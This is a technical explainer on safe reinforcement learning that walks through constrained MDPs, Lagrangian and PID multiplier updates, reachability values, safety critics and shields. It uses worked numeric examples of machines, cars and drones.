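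When the penalty is large enough, an entropy bonus also helps by keeping the agent away from cliffs, where fewer actions are safe and it can therefore earn less of the bonus. The researchers tested this on a simulated pendulum that failed if it tipped more than 90 degrees from upright, with a penalty of 90. The reward encouraged the agent to tilt the pendulum towards 40 degrees, an angle from which the motor was too weak to recover. Agents trained at higher temperatures held the pendulum closer to upright and withstood stronger random disturbances to their actions.

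With a penalty of 500, higher temperatures again made a one-legged hopping robot more resistant to disturbances, but it hopped more slowly. In some training runs it learned to stand still and collect the bonus for not falling over.

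## How does an agent learn under a budget for unsafe states?

The usual learning algorithms adjust the penalty for unsafe states during training, raising it while the agent exceeds the budget and lowering it when the agent is under budget. A designer who sets a budget therefore does not have to calculate a penalty in advance.

The problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) from the first section, with a safety cost c at each step and a cost budget d. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_c(π) its expected total cost, usually discounted like the return, the task is to

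maximise J(π) among all policies with J_c(π) ≤ d.

The simplest safety cost is 1 in the failure set and 0 everywhere else. Mathematicians were studying problems that limit such a cost by the 1980s, and Eitan Altman's 1999 book became the standard reference. When there are few states and the designer knows how the environment behaves, linear programming finds the best policy directly. An agent that uses a neural network and doesn't know how the environment behaves has to approximate that policy by trial and error.

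The machine from the first section, with γ = 0.9 and q = 0.1, becomes a small CMDP if breaking it incurs a one-time cost of 1. The expected discounted cost of running fast is then its discounted risk, 0.474. Running slowly has no cost, but running fast returns 0.526 more. Always running fast would exceed a budget of 0.1, so the agent does best by choosing at random at the start of each episode, with a 21 per cent chance of running fast throughout. This uses the whole budget, because 0.21 × 0.474 ≈ 0.1, and gives an expected return of 10.11. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) gives a linear program that finds optimal mixtures of deterministic policies.

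### A second value function

An ordinary value function predicts only future reward, so an agent with a budget must also predict future cost. The cost value of a state is the total cost the agent can expect from that state onward. The agent can learn it the same way it learns the ordinary value, as Geibel and Wysotzki's agents did with risk. Researchers call the network that learns either kind of value a *critic*.

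Wachi and colleagues point out that if reward and cost have the same discount factor, the value of a weighted sum of the two signals is the weighted sum of their values. An agent can therefore train one critic on the reward minus λ times the cost, or train two critics and combine their outputs. When λ changes, an agent with two critics can recalculate values immediately, while a single critic has to relearn them from experience. For the machine, λ = 1 makes running fast worth 10.53 − 0.47 = 10.05, slightly more than running slowly, and λ = 1.2 makes it worth 9.96, slightly less. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, used separate critics to avoid this relearning, and *SGPC* (2026) describes two critics as the usual arrangement in current methods of this kind.

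### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to train under a budget uses the *Lagrangian*,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ[J_c(π) − d],

where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent simply maximises return minus λ times cost. In other words, λ is a penalty per unit of cost. The algorithm looks for the right λ while the agent learns:

1. The agent runs its current policy for some episodes and records the reward and cost of every step.
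2. It uses these records to estimate the policy's return and its total cost.
3. It changes the policy so as to increase the return minus λ times the cost.
4. It replaces λ with max(0, λ + η[J_c(π) − d]), where the learning rate η sets how fast λ moves, and starts again.

A policy that is 0.3 over budget raises λ by 0.3η, and one that is 0.1 under budget lowers it by 0.1η. The update takes the maximum with 0 because a negative λ would reward the agent for being unsafe.

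The table shows the machine over ten updates with η = 1 and a budget of 0.1, assuming that the agent estimates costs exactly and finds the best policy for each λ.

| Update | λ before | Best speed | Cost minus budget | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | +0.374 | 0.374 |
| 2 | 0.374 | fast | +0.374 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.747 | fast | +0.374 | 1.121 |
| 4 | 1.121 | slow | −0.1 | 1.021 |
| 5 | 1.021 | fast | +0.374 | 1.395 |
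| 6 | 1.395 | slow | −0.1 | 1.295 |
| 7 | 1.295 | slow | −0.1 | 1.195 |
| 8 | 1.195 | slow | −0.1 | 1.095 |
| 9 | 1.095 | fast | +0.374 | 1.468 |
| 10 | 1.468 | slow | −0.1 | 1.368 |

The two speeds are equally good when λ = 0.526/0.474, or about 1.11, which is also the smallest sufficient penalty calculated in the previous section. The agent runs fast when λ is below this value, which raises λ, and slowly when λ is above it, which lowers λ. Each fast update raises λ almost four times as much as a slow one lowers it, so in the long run the agent runs fast in 21 per cent of the updates and, averaged over training, uses exactly the budget.

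But no single policy in the table does so. If training stops after update 9, the designer gets a policy that is far over budget, and one update later, a policy that takes no risk. Keeping λ fixed at 1.11 would not help, because at that value the two speeds and every mixture of them score equally. A smaller η keeps λ closer to 1.11, but the policy still flips between the two speeds. Real agents change their policies gradually, so they oscillate more smoothly instead of jumping.

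Unlike a fixed penalty, a budget sets the same limit on unsafe states when the reward changes. If the designer multiplies all of the machine's rewards by 10, a budget of 0.1 still allows the same mixture, and λ rises to 11.1 automatically, though this takes 30 updates instead of 3. Stooke and colleagues avoid this delay by rescaling the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. With this change, their agents learned almost identically even when the rewards differed in size by a factor of 100.

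### Constrained policy optimisation

The Lagrangian method carries λ over from one update to the next, so λ reflects how unsafe the agent has been. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) proposed CPO, an algorithm that calculates a new multiplier for every update. It searches for the small change to the current policy that would increase the return most without taking the cost over the budget.

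CPO estimates how small changes in the network's weights would affect the return and the cost. It considers only policies close to the current one, within a *trust region*, because its estimates come from data that the current policy collected and become unreliable for policies further away. It then checks the proposed change against the data and shrinks it if the estimated cost is too high. If no change within the trust region would bring the policy back within budget, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only reduces the cost.

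Suppose the machine's agent runs fast with some probability at each step, and this probability starts at zero. CPO would raise it a little at a time and stop at about 12 per cent, where the expected cost reaches 0.1. The return there is 10.11, as high as for the mixture drawn once per episode, and the policy does not need to flip.

Achiam and colleagues prove that after an exact update the new policy's cost is at most

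d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²,

where δ is the size of the trust region and ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140, which means nothing for a failure that can cost at most 1. The practical algorithm also replaces the exact update with approximations. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, list errors from sampling, from simplifying the problem and from approximately inverting a large matrix, and observe that the recovery steps these errors make necessary do not always work.

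Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin to offset approximation errors. They increased the cost of each step by the probability, according to a learned model, of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The agent then receives a cost for approaching an unsafe state as well as for being in one. In their tests, this almost completely offset the errors. CPO kept the cost close to its limit in simulated robot tasks, although the cost was nearly within the limit even without the margin.

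The Lagrangian method did worse during training in the same study, most clearly with a four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle wider than its safe area. The robot stayed roughly within budget until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose sharply, faster than λ could adjust. Starting λ at 1,000 kept a simpler robot safe from the outset but could greatly reduce its return. It would not have solved the running robot's problem, because λ would have fallen again while the robot still moved too poorly to incur much cost.

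### Reward constrained policy optimisation

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) stays closer to the Lagrangian method. Its algorithm, RCPO, subtracts λc from the reward at every step and trains a single critic on the result, so it fits into most standard algorithms with few changes. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, which gives the agent time to adapt to each value of λ before it changes.

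RCPO is new in the range of constraints it can handle. A critic learns discounted sums, but a designer may want to limit something else, such as a robot's average motor torque over an episode or its chance of crashing. RCPO uses the discounted sum of costs to guide the policy and adjusts λ according to the quantity the designer wants to limit. Tessler and colleagues limited a rover's chance of crashing to 1 or 50 per cent in a grid world where shorter routes had more rocks. RCPO learned faster and more steadily than the Lagrangian method without a critic for discounted costs.

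Reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO) provably ends at a policy within the limit if every policy whose discounted cost can't be reduced by small changes also respects the limit. This assumption is easier to justify for a robot with a torque limit, which can stay within the limit by using no torque. It is harder to justify where doing nothing is dangerous, as for a car stalled on a level crossing.

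The proof also requires λ to change more slowly than the policy. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* reproduced one of the robot experiments but gave λ the higher learning rate, and the robot still learned to walk within its torque limit. The condition was apparently unnecessary in this task. But the theorem covers only the policy that learning ends with. Stooke and colleagues point out that when λ changes slowly, many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

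### Damping the multiplier

In the plain update, λ is the learning rate times the sum of all past excesses over the budget, except that it can't fall below zero. Engineers call this *integral control*, and its weakness is delay. Suppose the budget is 25, the learning rate is 0.1, and three successive policies have costs of 45, 35 and 25. Starting from 0, λ rises to 2, then 3, and stays at 3. The penalty is therefore at its highest when the cost reaches the budget, and it keeps pushing the agent to be more cautious than necessary. λ begins to fall only when the cost drops below 25, and by the time it is low enough to restore the reward's influence, the cost may be on its way above the budget again.

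Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the update, turning it into the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control that engineers use in thermostats and many other devices:

λ = max(0, K_I · accumulated excess + K_P · current excess + K_D · latest rise in cost).

With K_P = 0.1 and no third term, λ in the example becomes 4, 4 and 3. It rises more at first and starts to fall before the cost drops below the budget. The third term raises λ when the cost is rising. If the cost rises from 10 to 20, still within the budget of 25, the plain update leaves λ at 0. With K_P and K_D both at 0.1, λ is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the agent already has some incentive to slow down. The third term is zero when the cost falls, so it never counteracts the decrease.

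In most of the simulated robot tasks that Stooke and colleagues tried, costs oscillated or overshot the limit with the plain update. The proportional term removed most of the oscillation, and the derivative term could prevent the overshoot. Raising the learning rate also steadied the cost, but λ then jumped between extremes in response to noise, and the agents earned less reward.

### Violations during learning in recent work

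Damping has not removed the problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of training various agents spent over budget. The paper's own method, ADRC, estimates how noise and policy changes are disturbing the cost and corrects λ for them. It also starts with a target near the agent's current cost and smoothly lowers that target to the real budget. The table shows the share of training over budget for PPO and the related algorithm TRPO on two tasks with simulated cars.

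| Task and algorithm | Plain update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| CarPush, TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |

ADRC is a clear improvement in all four rows, but even the best agent was over budget for more than a quarter of its training. On RacecarGoal with two other algorithms, ADRC lowered the share of training spent over budget by only three or four percentage points from the plain update, to about 70 per cent. Some of these violations are deliberate, because the moving target permits them early on so that the agent can explore. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but on a real road it would mean accepting collisions as part of training.

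*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) focuses on how an agent returns to its budget after exceeding it. It adds a temporary correction to λ, proportional to the excess and divided by the square of the cost's sensitivity to changes in the policy. The correction is therefore weaker when a small change in the policy has a large effect on the cost, because a strong correction would overshoot. It disappears once the agent is within budget, so it does not change the solution to the original problem. A simulated four-legged robot returned to its budget after an average of 3.6 rounds of training when the cost was insensitive to policy changes, and 5.3 when it was sensitive.

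For rules that must hold at every step, researchers are also replacing the single λ with a network that gives each state its own multiplier. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using a network makes the oscillation worse, partly because it also raises the penalty in safe states near a hazard.

These delays cause real damage when the agent trains outside a simulator. In the machine example, with η = 0.01 instead of 1, λ takes 298 updates to reach 1.11, and the agent runs the machine fast until then. If it tries each policy on ten machines and runs them until they break, it wrecks 2,980 machines before it first slows down.

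### What an average budget allows

An agent can keep to its budget and still have disastrous episodes, because the budget limits the expected cost per episode. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each step in an unsafe state adds 1 to the cost, and the budget is 25 per episode. An agent that spends 25 steps of every episode in unsafe states meets the budget. A second agent that spends 25 of every 1,000 episodes entirely in unsafe states, and stays safe in the rest, also meets it. The violation rates above don't distinguish between these agents either, since they count a round of training as safe if its average cost is within the limit. A stricter formulation in the survey by Wachi and colleagues rules out the second agent by requiring the total cost to stay within the budget in every episode, with probability 1.

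The expected value also averages over all starting states. With a budget of 0.1 and ten equally likely starting points, a delivery robot stays within the budget even if it crashes every time it starts from one of them, as long as it never crashes from the other nine. Geibel and Wysotzki were stricter in their grid experiment, where they compared the risk from each starting square with the limit.

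Discounting can also hide differences in the probability of failure. Under the budget of 0.1, the machine has two optimal policies with the same return of 10.11. If the agent picks its speed at random once per episode, it wrecks 21 per cent of its machines. If it instead runs fast at random on 12 per cent of all steps, it eventually wrecks every machine, after 81 steps on average. Both policies have the same discounted cost because later failures count for less. A designer who cares about the probability of failure should leave the cost undiscounted, as Stooke and colleagues did in their experiments. This is possible when episodes have a fixed length.

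### Why not set the budget to zero?

A budget of zero (d = 0) seems to solve these problems, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if the agent practically never incurs it. But the plain update can then raise λ and never lower it, because it adds η times the cost to λ.

This is not a problem for the two-speed machine. With η = 1, λ rises to 0.474, 0.947 and then 1.421, at which point the agent runs the machine slowly. There are no more costs, so λ stays there. On the machine with a dial, λ keeps growing, because no finite penalty brings the best setting down to zero and there is always a little cost. After a million updates, λ is about 190 and still rising. λ also keeps growing for an agent that keeps some randomness in its actions, wherever one of those actions can cause a failure.

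Noise makes the problem with a zero budget worse, because an unlucky batch of episodes early in training raises λ permanently, even if the agent later learns to handle the situation safely. The agent then becomes as overcautious as it would under an oversized fixed penalty. A zero budget also has less theoretical support. Belouadah and colleagues assume that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, which is impossible when the budget is zero because no policy can have an expected cost below zero. A small positive budget allows λ to come down again, but it also permits some failures.

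## How can a safety rule hold at every state?

A cost budget limits an average, so single steps or whole episodes can still go badly. A *state-wise constraint* is a rule that must hold at every step. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is positive when the rule is broken and zero or negative otherwise, and requires

h(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t.

For a car approaching an obstacle, h can be minus the distance left in metres, so it is −30 when the obstacle is 30 metres ahead and 5 when the car is 5 metres past the point of impact. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses the same function and distinguishes two sets of states. The *safe set* contains every state that satisfies the rule now. The *feasible set* of a policy contains the states from which that policy satisfies the rule forever.

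At 20 metres per second, the car from the first section needs 40 metres to stop. With 30 metres left, it is in the safe set but not in any policy's feasible set. With 50 metres left, it is in the feasible set of a policy that brakes at once, but not of a policy that never brakes. The viability kernel is the set of states that are feasible under at least one policy.

### The worst moment ahead

An agent can find the kernel by learning a *reachability value* V(s), the highest value h will ever take if the agent behaves as safely as possible from s onwards. An ordinary cost value adds up violations, whereas the reachability value records only the worst moment. If V(s) is zero or negative, some course of action satisfies the rule forever. If it is positive, none does. In a world without chance,

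V(s) = max(h(s), min over actions of V(s′)),

where s′ is the next state. The worst moment is either now or later, and the safest action makes the later one as mild as possible.

In the car example, suppose each step lasts one second and the driver can either brake fully or hold the speed. Braking to a stop from 20 metres per second takes four steps, which cover 17.5, 12.5, 7.5 and 2.5 metres. The calculation starts with V = h at every state, then repeatedly applies the formula to all states.

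| Updates | V at 20 m/s with 30 m left | V at 20 m/s with 50 m left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | −50 |
| 1 | −12.5 | −32.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −20 |
| 3 | 7.5 | −12.5 |
| 4 | 10 | −10 |

Further updates change nothing. The first car will overshoot by 10 metres even with perfect braking, and the second can stop with 10 metres to spare. Each update carries information back one step, so a violation three seconds ahead first appears in the third update.

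The same calculation also gives a value for each action. If the car with 50 metres left holds its speed for a second, it will still be travelling at 20 metres per second but with 30 metres left, where V is 10. Holding its speed therefore has a value of 10, so only braking is allowed. With 70 metres left, the car may either brake or hold its speed.

The task reward does not appear in the formula, so V stays the same when the reward changes. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, see this as a practical advantage. A Lagrangian agent's cost estimates and policy depend on each other, which makes training unstable. A safe set computed without the reward does not shift as the agent gets better at its task.

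Learning algorithms usually add a discount factor so that the estimates settle:

V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max(h(s), min over actions of V(s′)).

Discounting can make an unsafe state look safe. With 38 metres left at 20 metres per second, the true value is 2, because the car needs two more metres to stop. The discounted formula gives 1.3 for γ = 0.99, which still classifies the state as unsafe, but −5.0 for γ = 0.9, which classifies it as safe. The discounted value approaches the true one only as γ approaches 1.

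### A multiplier for every state

Under a state-wise rule, a single Lagrange multiplier for all states tends to make the agent too timid where there is no danger and too bold where there is. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* therefore trains a network that gives each state s its own multiplier λ(s). A second network estimates F(s), the discounted number of rule-breaking steps to expect from s onwards. From time to time the algorithm computes a target for each sampled state,

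max(0, λ(s) + ρ[F(s) − d]),

and trains the multiplier network to match it. Here ρ sets the size of the change and d is a tolerance. With λ = 1, ρ = 2 and d = 0.1, the target is 1.4 for a state with F = 0.3 and 0.9 for one with F = 0.05. The policy also incurs a penalty that grows with the square of F, which takes effect immediately while the multipliers are still catching up.

If d were zero, the multipliers could only rise, like the single multiplier under a budget of zero. The researchers set d to 0.1 to prevent excessive caution. With their discount factor of 0.99, a policy that breaks the rule at random on one step in a thousand has an F of about 0.1, so even this state-wise method tolerates occasional violations.

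The designer needs only a label for each state the agent visits, not a model of the environment, but the agent has to learn F partly from real violations. The proof that the method reaches the best safe policy assumes a deterministic environment, networks that can represent every function exactly, and a return that is concave in the policy and an F that is convex in it. Real tasks need not meet that last condition. If the agent underestimates F in a dangerous state, the multiplier there stays too low, so the algorithm trains two estimates of F and uses the higher one. In a navigation task, the multipliers around an obstacle were higher when the robot moved faster and so needed more room to brake.

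### Making the remaining budget part of the state

An agent that knows how much of its safety budget is left can become more careful as the budget runs out. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget, z, to the state. It starts at d, the full budget, and becomes (z − c)/γ after a step with safety cost c. Dividing by γ accounts for discounting. The agent receives its usual reward while z is at least zero and a reward of minus infinity once z is negative.

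If some policy can always stay within the budget, the best policy under this rule also does so with probability 1. An agent can therefore no longer offset a few disastrous episodes with many safe ones. With a budget of 25 unsafe steps and no discounting, an episode exceeds the budget at its 26th unsafe step. A budget of zero turns the limit into a state-wise constraint.

The method needs only the cost of each step and works with any standard algorithm, because it changes the environment rather than the learner. One trained policy can also serve several budgets, since the budget is just the starting value of z. But no algorithm can learn from infinite numbers, so Sootla and colleagues use a large finite loss. They prove that the optimal values approach those of the strict problem as this loss grows. Any fixed loss is still a penalty for exceeding the budget, so the designer again has to ask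 whether it is large enough. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that a constraint that must hold with probability 1 can cause problems for dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation of values that such methods rely on.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) replaces the infinite loss with a bounded one. Its z is the total violation so far, which safe steps can reduce. The method subtracts the increase in a function Φ(z) from the agent's reward. Φ is flat below zero, then curves upwards and finally rises in a straight line. If the curve ends at z = 100 and the final slope is 10, a violation of 1 reduces the reward by 0.05 when z is 0, by 5.05 when z is 50, and by 10 when z is above 100.

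These losses cancel, as the terms do in potential-based shaping, leaving only −Φ(z) for the final z. Yu and colleagues use this leftover term deliberately, to penalize the agent for any violation it has not made up for. They prove that total violation and lost reward both grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average violation per step tends to zero. That suits a limit on the average delay in a wireless network, where a fast hour can make up for a slow one, but not a rule against collisions, which later safe steps can't undo.

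Tracking the budget is also harder when the limit applies to the *expected* cost and outcomes depend on chance. Brahmanage and Kumar note that subtracting the actual costs no longer works. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and an action has a one-in-ten chance of a cost of 1. Its expected cost is 0.1, so the agent may take it. Nine times out of ten the action incurs no cost, so the budget is still 0.1 and the agent may take the same gamble again. If it keeps doing so, it eventually incurs the cost of 1. Brahmanage and Kumar enforce the limit by tracking a different quantity.

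### A safety critic and a recovery policy

A designer can also use separate policies for the task and for safety. In Recovery RL, a task policy proposes an action and a *safety critic* estimates the risk of future failure if the agent takes it. If the estimate is above a threshold, a *recovery policy*, which has learned only to reduce that risk, chooses the action instead. The task policy can then maximize the reward without a penalty added to it.

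*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) makes the same division within one policy. Its safety critic learns the discounted reachability value, V. Where V is zero or negative, the policy learns to maximise reward among the actions the critic allows. Where V is positive, it learns to reduce the worst violation, regardless of reward. The allowed actions may form separate groups. For example, a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but a policy that averages the two would hit it. The method therefore uses a *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise.

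This method does not need a model of the environment either, but its safety depends on the critic. If the critic's error never exceeds ε, requiring V ≤ −ε instead of V ≤ 0 excludes every unsafe state. For the car at 20 metres per second, an error of up to 3 metres would mean requiring a distance of 43 metres instead of 40. Li and colleagues concede that ε is hard to know in practice, and their experiments used no margin.

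The method was tested on two simulated robots with a speed limit. The table gives averages over five training runs. RAC is an earlier reachability method with a simpler kind of policy, and CAL is a Lagrangian method with a budget of 25 steps over the limit per episode.

| Method | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: steps over the limit | Swimmer: return | Swimmer: steps over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
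| Safe Score Matching | 2,754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |
| RAC | 5,014 | 391.7 | 75 | 14.5 |
| CAL | 2,631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |

On HalfCheetah, the new method had almost no violations and a slightly higher return than CAL. RAC's high average return came with heavy speeding, and two of its five runs broke the speed limit on almost every step. RAC is also designed to satisfy the rule at every state, so an agent can still be unsafe under a correctly stated constraint if it fails to learn it.

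Hao and colleagues use a safety critic to steer learning instead of switching between goals. In the simplest case, the critic predicts γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation, or 0 if there will be none. Their algorithm, CCPO, computes one policy change to raise the return and another to lower the risk. When the two conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other and combines what is left. Every such update provably raises the return and lowers the risk if the gradients are exact and the steps are small enough, but a real agent has only estimated gradients.

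One of their tests is the braking problem itself, with 15 combinations of speed and distance as starting points. CCPO stopped in time from all of them, at a cost 1.05 per cent above the optimum on average. CPO, the trust-region method from the previous section, also stopped in time but cost 39.44 per cent more than necessary. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier failed from at least one starting point. Hao and colleagues also compared methods on simulated navigation tasks, including these two:

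| Method | CarGoal: violation rate | CarGoal: return | RacecarGoal: violation rate | RacecarGoal: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 0.48% | 28.61 | 4.49% | 13.86 |
| FRI, which learns and expands a safe region | 6.56% | 30.71 | 83.55% | 25.86 |
| CPO | 46.89% | 12.68 | 26.12% | 17.70 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 48.47% | 25.75 | 17.63% | 3.28 |

On CarGoal, CCPO gave up little return to achieve near-perfect safety. On RacecarGoal, it gave up more and still broke the rule at a rate of 4.49 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours CCPO, because CPO and the Lagrangian method are designed to keep an average cost within a budget, not to avoid every violation.

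### Shields

The methods described so far learn what is dangerous, so they make mistakes while they learn. A *shield* instead uses a model that the designer supplies before training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to install a shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and a post-shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

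An algorithm computes a shield by marking the failure states as dangerous and working backwards. It marks any other state from which every action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield then blocks every action that could lead to a marked state. For a delivery drone in a gusty city, the marked states include squares near a building from which the wind could force a crash two or three moves later. Computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the model, and current methods can handle billions of states. The model can leave out whatever does not affect safety, such as the delivery address.

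The agent is guaranteed never to fail, even on its first day of training, only if the model is correct. Suppose a shield assumes that a car's brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, but on a wet road they manage only 4. At 20 metres per second and 45 metres from an obstacle, the shield classifies the car as safe because it calculates a stopping distance of 40 metres. The car actually needs 50 metres, so even with immediate full braking it hits the obstacle at 6.3 metres per second. A shield also cannot correct for a camera that fails to recognise the obstacle.

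One remedy is to make the agent satisfy its constraints under every one of a set of sampled models of the environment, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* does (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026). If the sampled models assume the car can brake at 5, 4.5 or 4 m/s², it has to leave 50 metres, enough for the weakest brakes. If the true figure is 3.5, it needs 57 metres, so the gap is too short. The paper proves that the agent stays safe throughout learning with high probability, under assumptions about how regular the system is.

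When chance makes it impossible to guarantee safety, a shield can limit the probability of failure instead. But a shield that checks only the risk still ahead can let the agent exceed the limit overall. In a thought experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, an agent makes four choices in a row, each between a harmless action and one with a 10 per cent chance of failure, and its total risk must not exceed 10 per cent. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could choose only harmless actions afterwards and keep the remaining risk within 10 per cent. Taking the risky action four times brings the total risk to 34 per cent.

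*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves this by adding a permitted level of risk to the state. When the agent acts, it assigns a new level to each possible next state, and the average of these levels, weighted by probability, must not exceed the current level. Failure has a level of 1. In the thought experiment, the agent starts at 0.1. The risky action has a 0.1 probability of failure, which adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the average. The level after survival must therefore be 0, so the agent can take only harmless actions from then on. The paper proves that the probability of failure stays within the limit during training and afterwards, provided the designer knows the transition probabilities relevant to safety.

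### Gradual takeover

A shield that overrides the agent can also slow its learning. If a backup controller replaces many different unsafe actions with the same safe one, all of them have the same outcome, and the agent cannot learn which was closer to being right. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, propose AutoSafe, which blends the two sources of control:

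executed action = (1 − w) × learned action + w × safe action.

The weight w is 0 well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at its boundary, so the safe controller takes over gradually and the agent's random exploration fades out. The agent learns how early w should start to rise. The safe controller comes from a model of the system, and the designer verifies it in advance.

The table gives average violation counts and returns over five runs, for a simulated four-rotor drone and a four-legged robot.

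| Method | Drone: violations | Drone: return | Four-legged robot: violations | Four-legged robot: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSafe | 0 | 740.8 | 0 | 2,015.2 |
| Abrupt switch to the safe controller | 50.0 | 17.5 | 0.2 | 1,880.5 |
| Reward penalty | 8,391.0 | 0.1 | 2,082.4 | 408.5 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 262,756.2 | 0.0 | 17,824.6 | 17.9 |

The large gap between the upper and lower halves of the table partly reflects prior knowledge. AutoSafe and the abrupt switch had a verified safe controller from the start, whereas the other two agents had to learn from their violations. Comparing the first two rows is fairer because both methods use the same safe controller. Gradual takeover helped greatly on the drone and much less on the robot. In two simpler tasks, both methods avoided all violations, and abrupt switching earned slightly more reward in one of them, blood glucose control.

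### Too much caution

Safety margins add up. A car that allows for weak brakes and an error of 3 metres in its critic leaves 53 metres when 40 would be enough, and in dense traffic it might never move. In a drone experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, the wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone off course at each step. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour around a building. Shields that allowed a 3 or 5 per cent chance of a crash within 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, a little further from the walls than an unshielded drone. The agents with these two shields learned faster and earned more reward than the agent with the strict shield or the one with no shield.

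A low number of accidents can also be misleading. An agent that classifies nearly every state as unsafe rarely calls a dangerous state safe, but it is not very useful. Li and colleagues therefore report both how many states a method accepts as safe and how many of those turn out to be unsafe. When their drone compared 32 candidate actions instead of 8 to estimate V, the observed violations disappeared, but the drone ended up farther from its target.

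### When no safe action is left

A gust of wind or an error in the model can put an agent in a state where every action breaks the rule, so the constraint no longer helps the agent choose. Könighofer and colleagues recommend preparing a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action available.

The least bad action depends on how the designer defined h. With 30 metres left at 20 metres per second, the car overshoots by 10 metres if it brakes now and by 30 if it waits a second, so braking now has the better reachability value. If h only recorded whether the car had crashed, both actions would have the same value, and the critic would not steer the policy towards braking.

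The budget in *Sauté RL* has the same problem. Once z is negative it stays negative, and the agent incurs the same loss at every step whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer one further violation to a hundred. The bounded loss of Yu and colleagues avoids this because each further violation adds to the loss. With state-dependent multipliers, F stays above the tolerance in a state where failure is unavoidable and close. The multiplier there therefore rises at every update, and the network can also raise it in nearby safe states.

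## When can a penalty replace a constraint, and when can it not?

A penalty can replace a constraint when the designer allows no risk and the agent can avoid failure with certainty. If the designer allows a small risk, there may be no penalty that makes the right policy better than all others.

### No risk at all

In a deterministic environment where failure follows within a limited time, every penalty above a finite threshold leads an exact optimiser to the same policies as the strict constraint. Massiani and colleagues explain that this works because forbidding failure amounts to forbidding the actions that lead out of the viability kernel. Removing those actions leaves an ordinary, unconstrained MDP.

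For the car in the first section, the forbidden actions depend only on its current speed and distance, not on what it did earlier or how often it crashes on other trips. A large enough penalty has the same effect as deleting the forbidden actions, because it lowers each one's value below that of the best permitted action.

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy that is best from every starting state. So does the zero-risk problem, but if a small risk is permitted, the optimal policy may have to randomize and may depend on the starting state.

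### A small permitted risk

Massiani and colleagues show this with a two-state example. The agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or take a risky action that earns 1 and always ends in failure. The discount factor γ is 0.1, and the reward arrives one step later, so it is worth 0.1. The designer limits the discounted risk to 0.01. If the agent takes the risky action with probability θ, its return and its discounted risk are both 0.1θ. The best policy within the limit therefore takes the risky action with probability 0.1.

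If the designer replaces the limit with a penalty p, subtracted one step after the reward, the agent's return becomes 0.1θ − 0.01pθ.

| Penalty p | Return | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.01θ | always take the risky action |
| 10 | 0 | any policy |
| 11 | −0.01θ | never take the risky action |

Only a penalty of exactly 10 is compatible with the right policy, and at that value an agent that always fails scores as well as one that never fails. The penalty also doesn't depend on the limit. If the designer raises the limit to 0.05, the right policy takes the risky action half the time, but the only compatible penalty is still 10.

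The calculation assumes that the agent makes the choice only once. If the agent faces the same choice at every step for as long as it stays safe, the right probability is 9.1 per cent, and the compatible penalty does not change. The two-speed machine behaved the same way at a penalty of 1.11. An agent that maximises return will mix two actions only if they have equal values, and it then has no reason to prefer one mixture to another.

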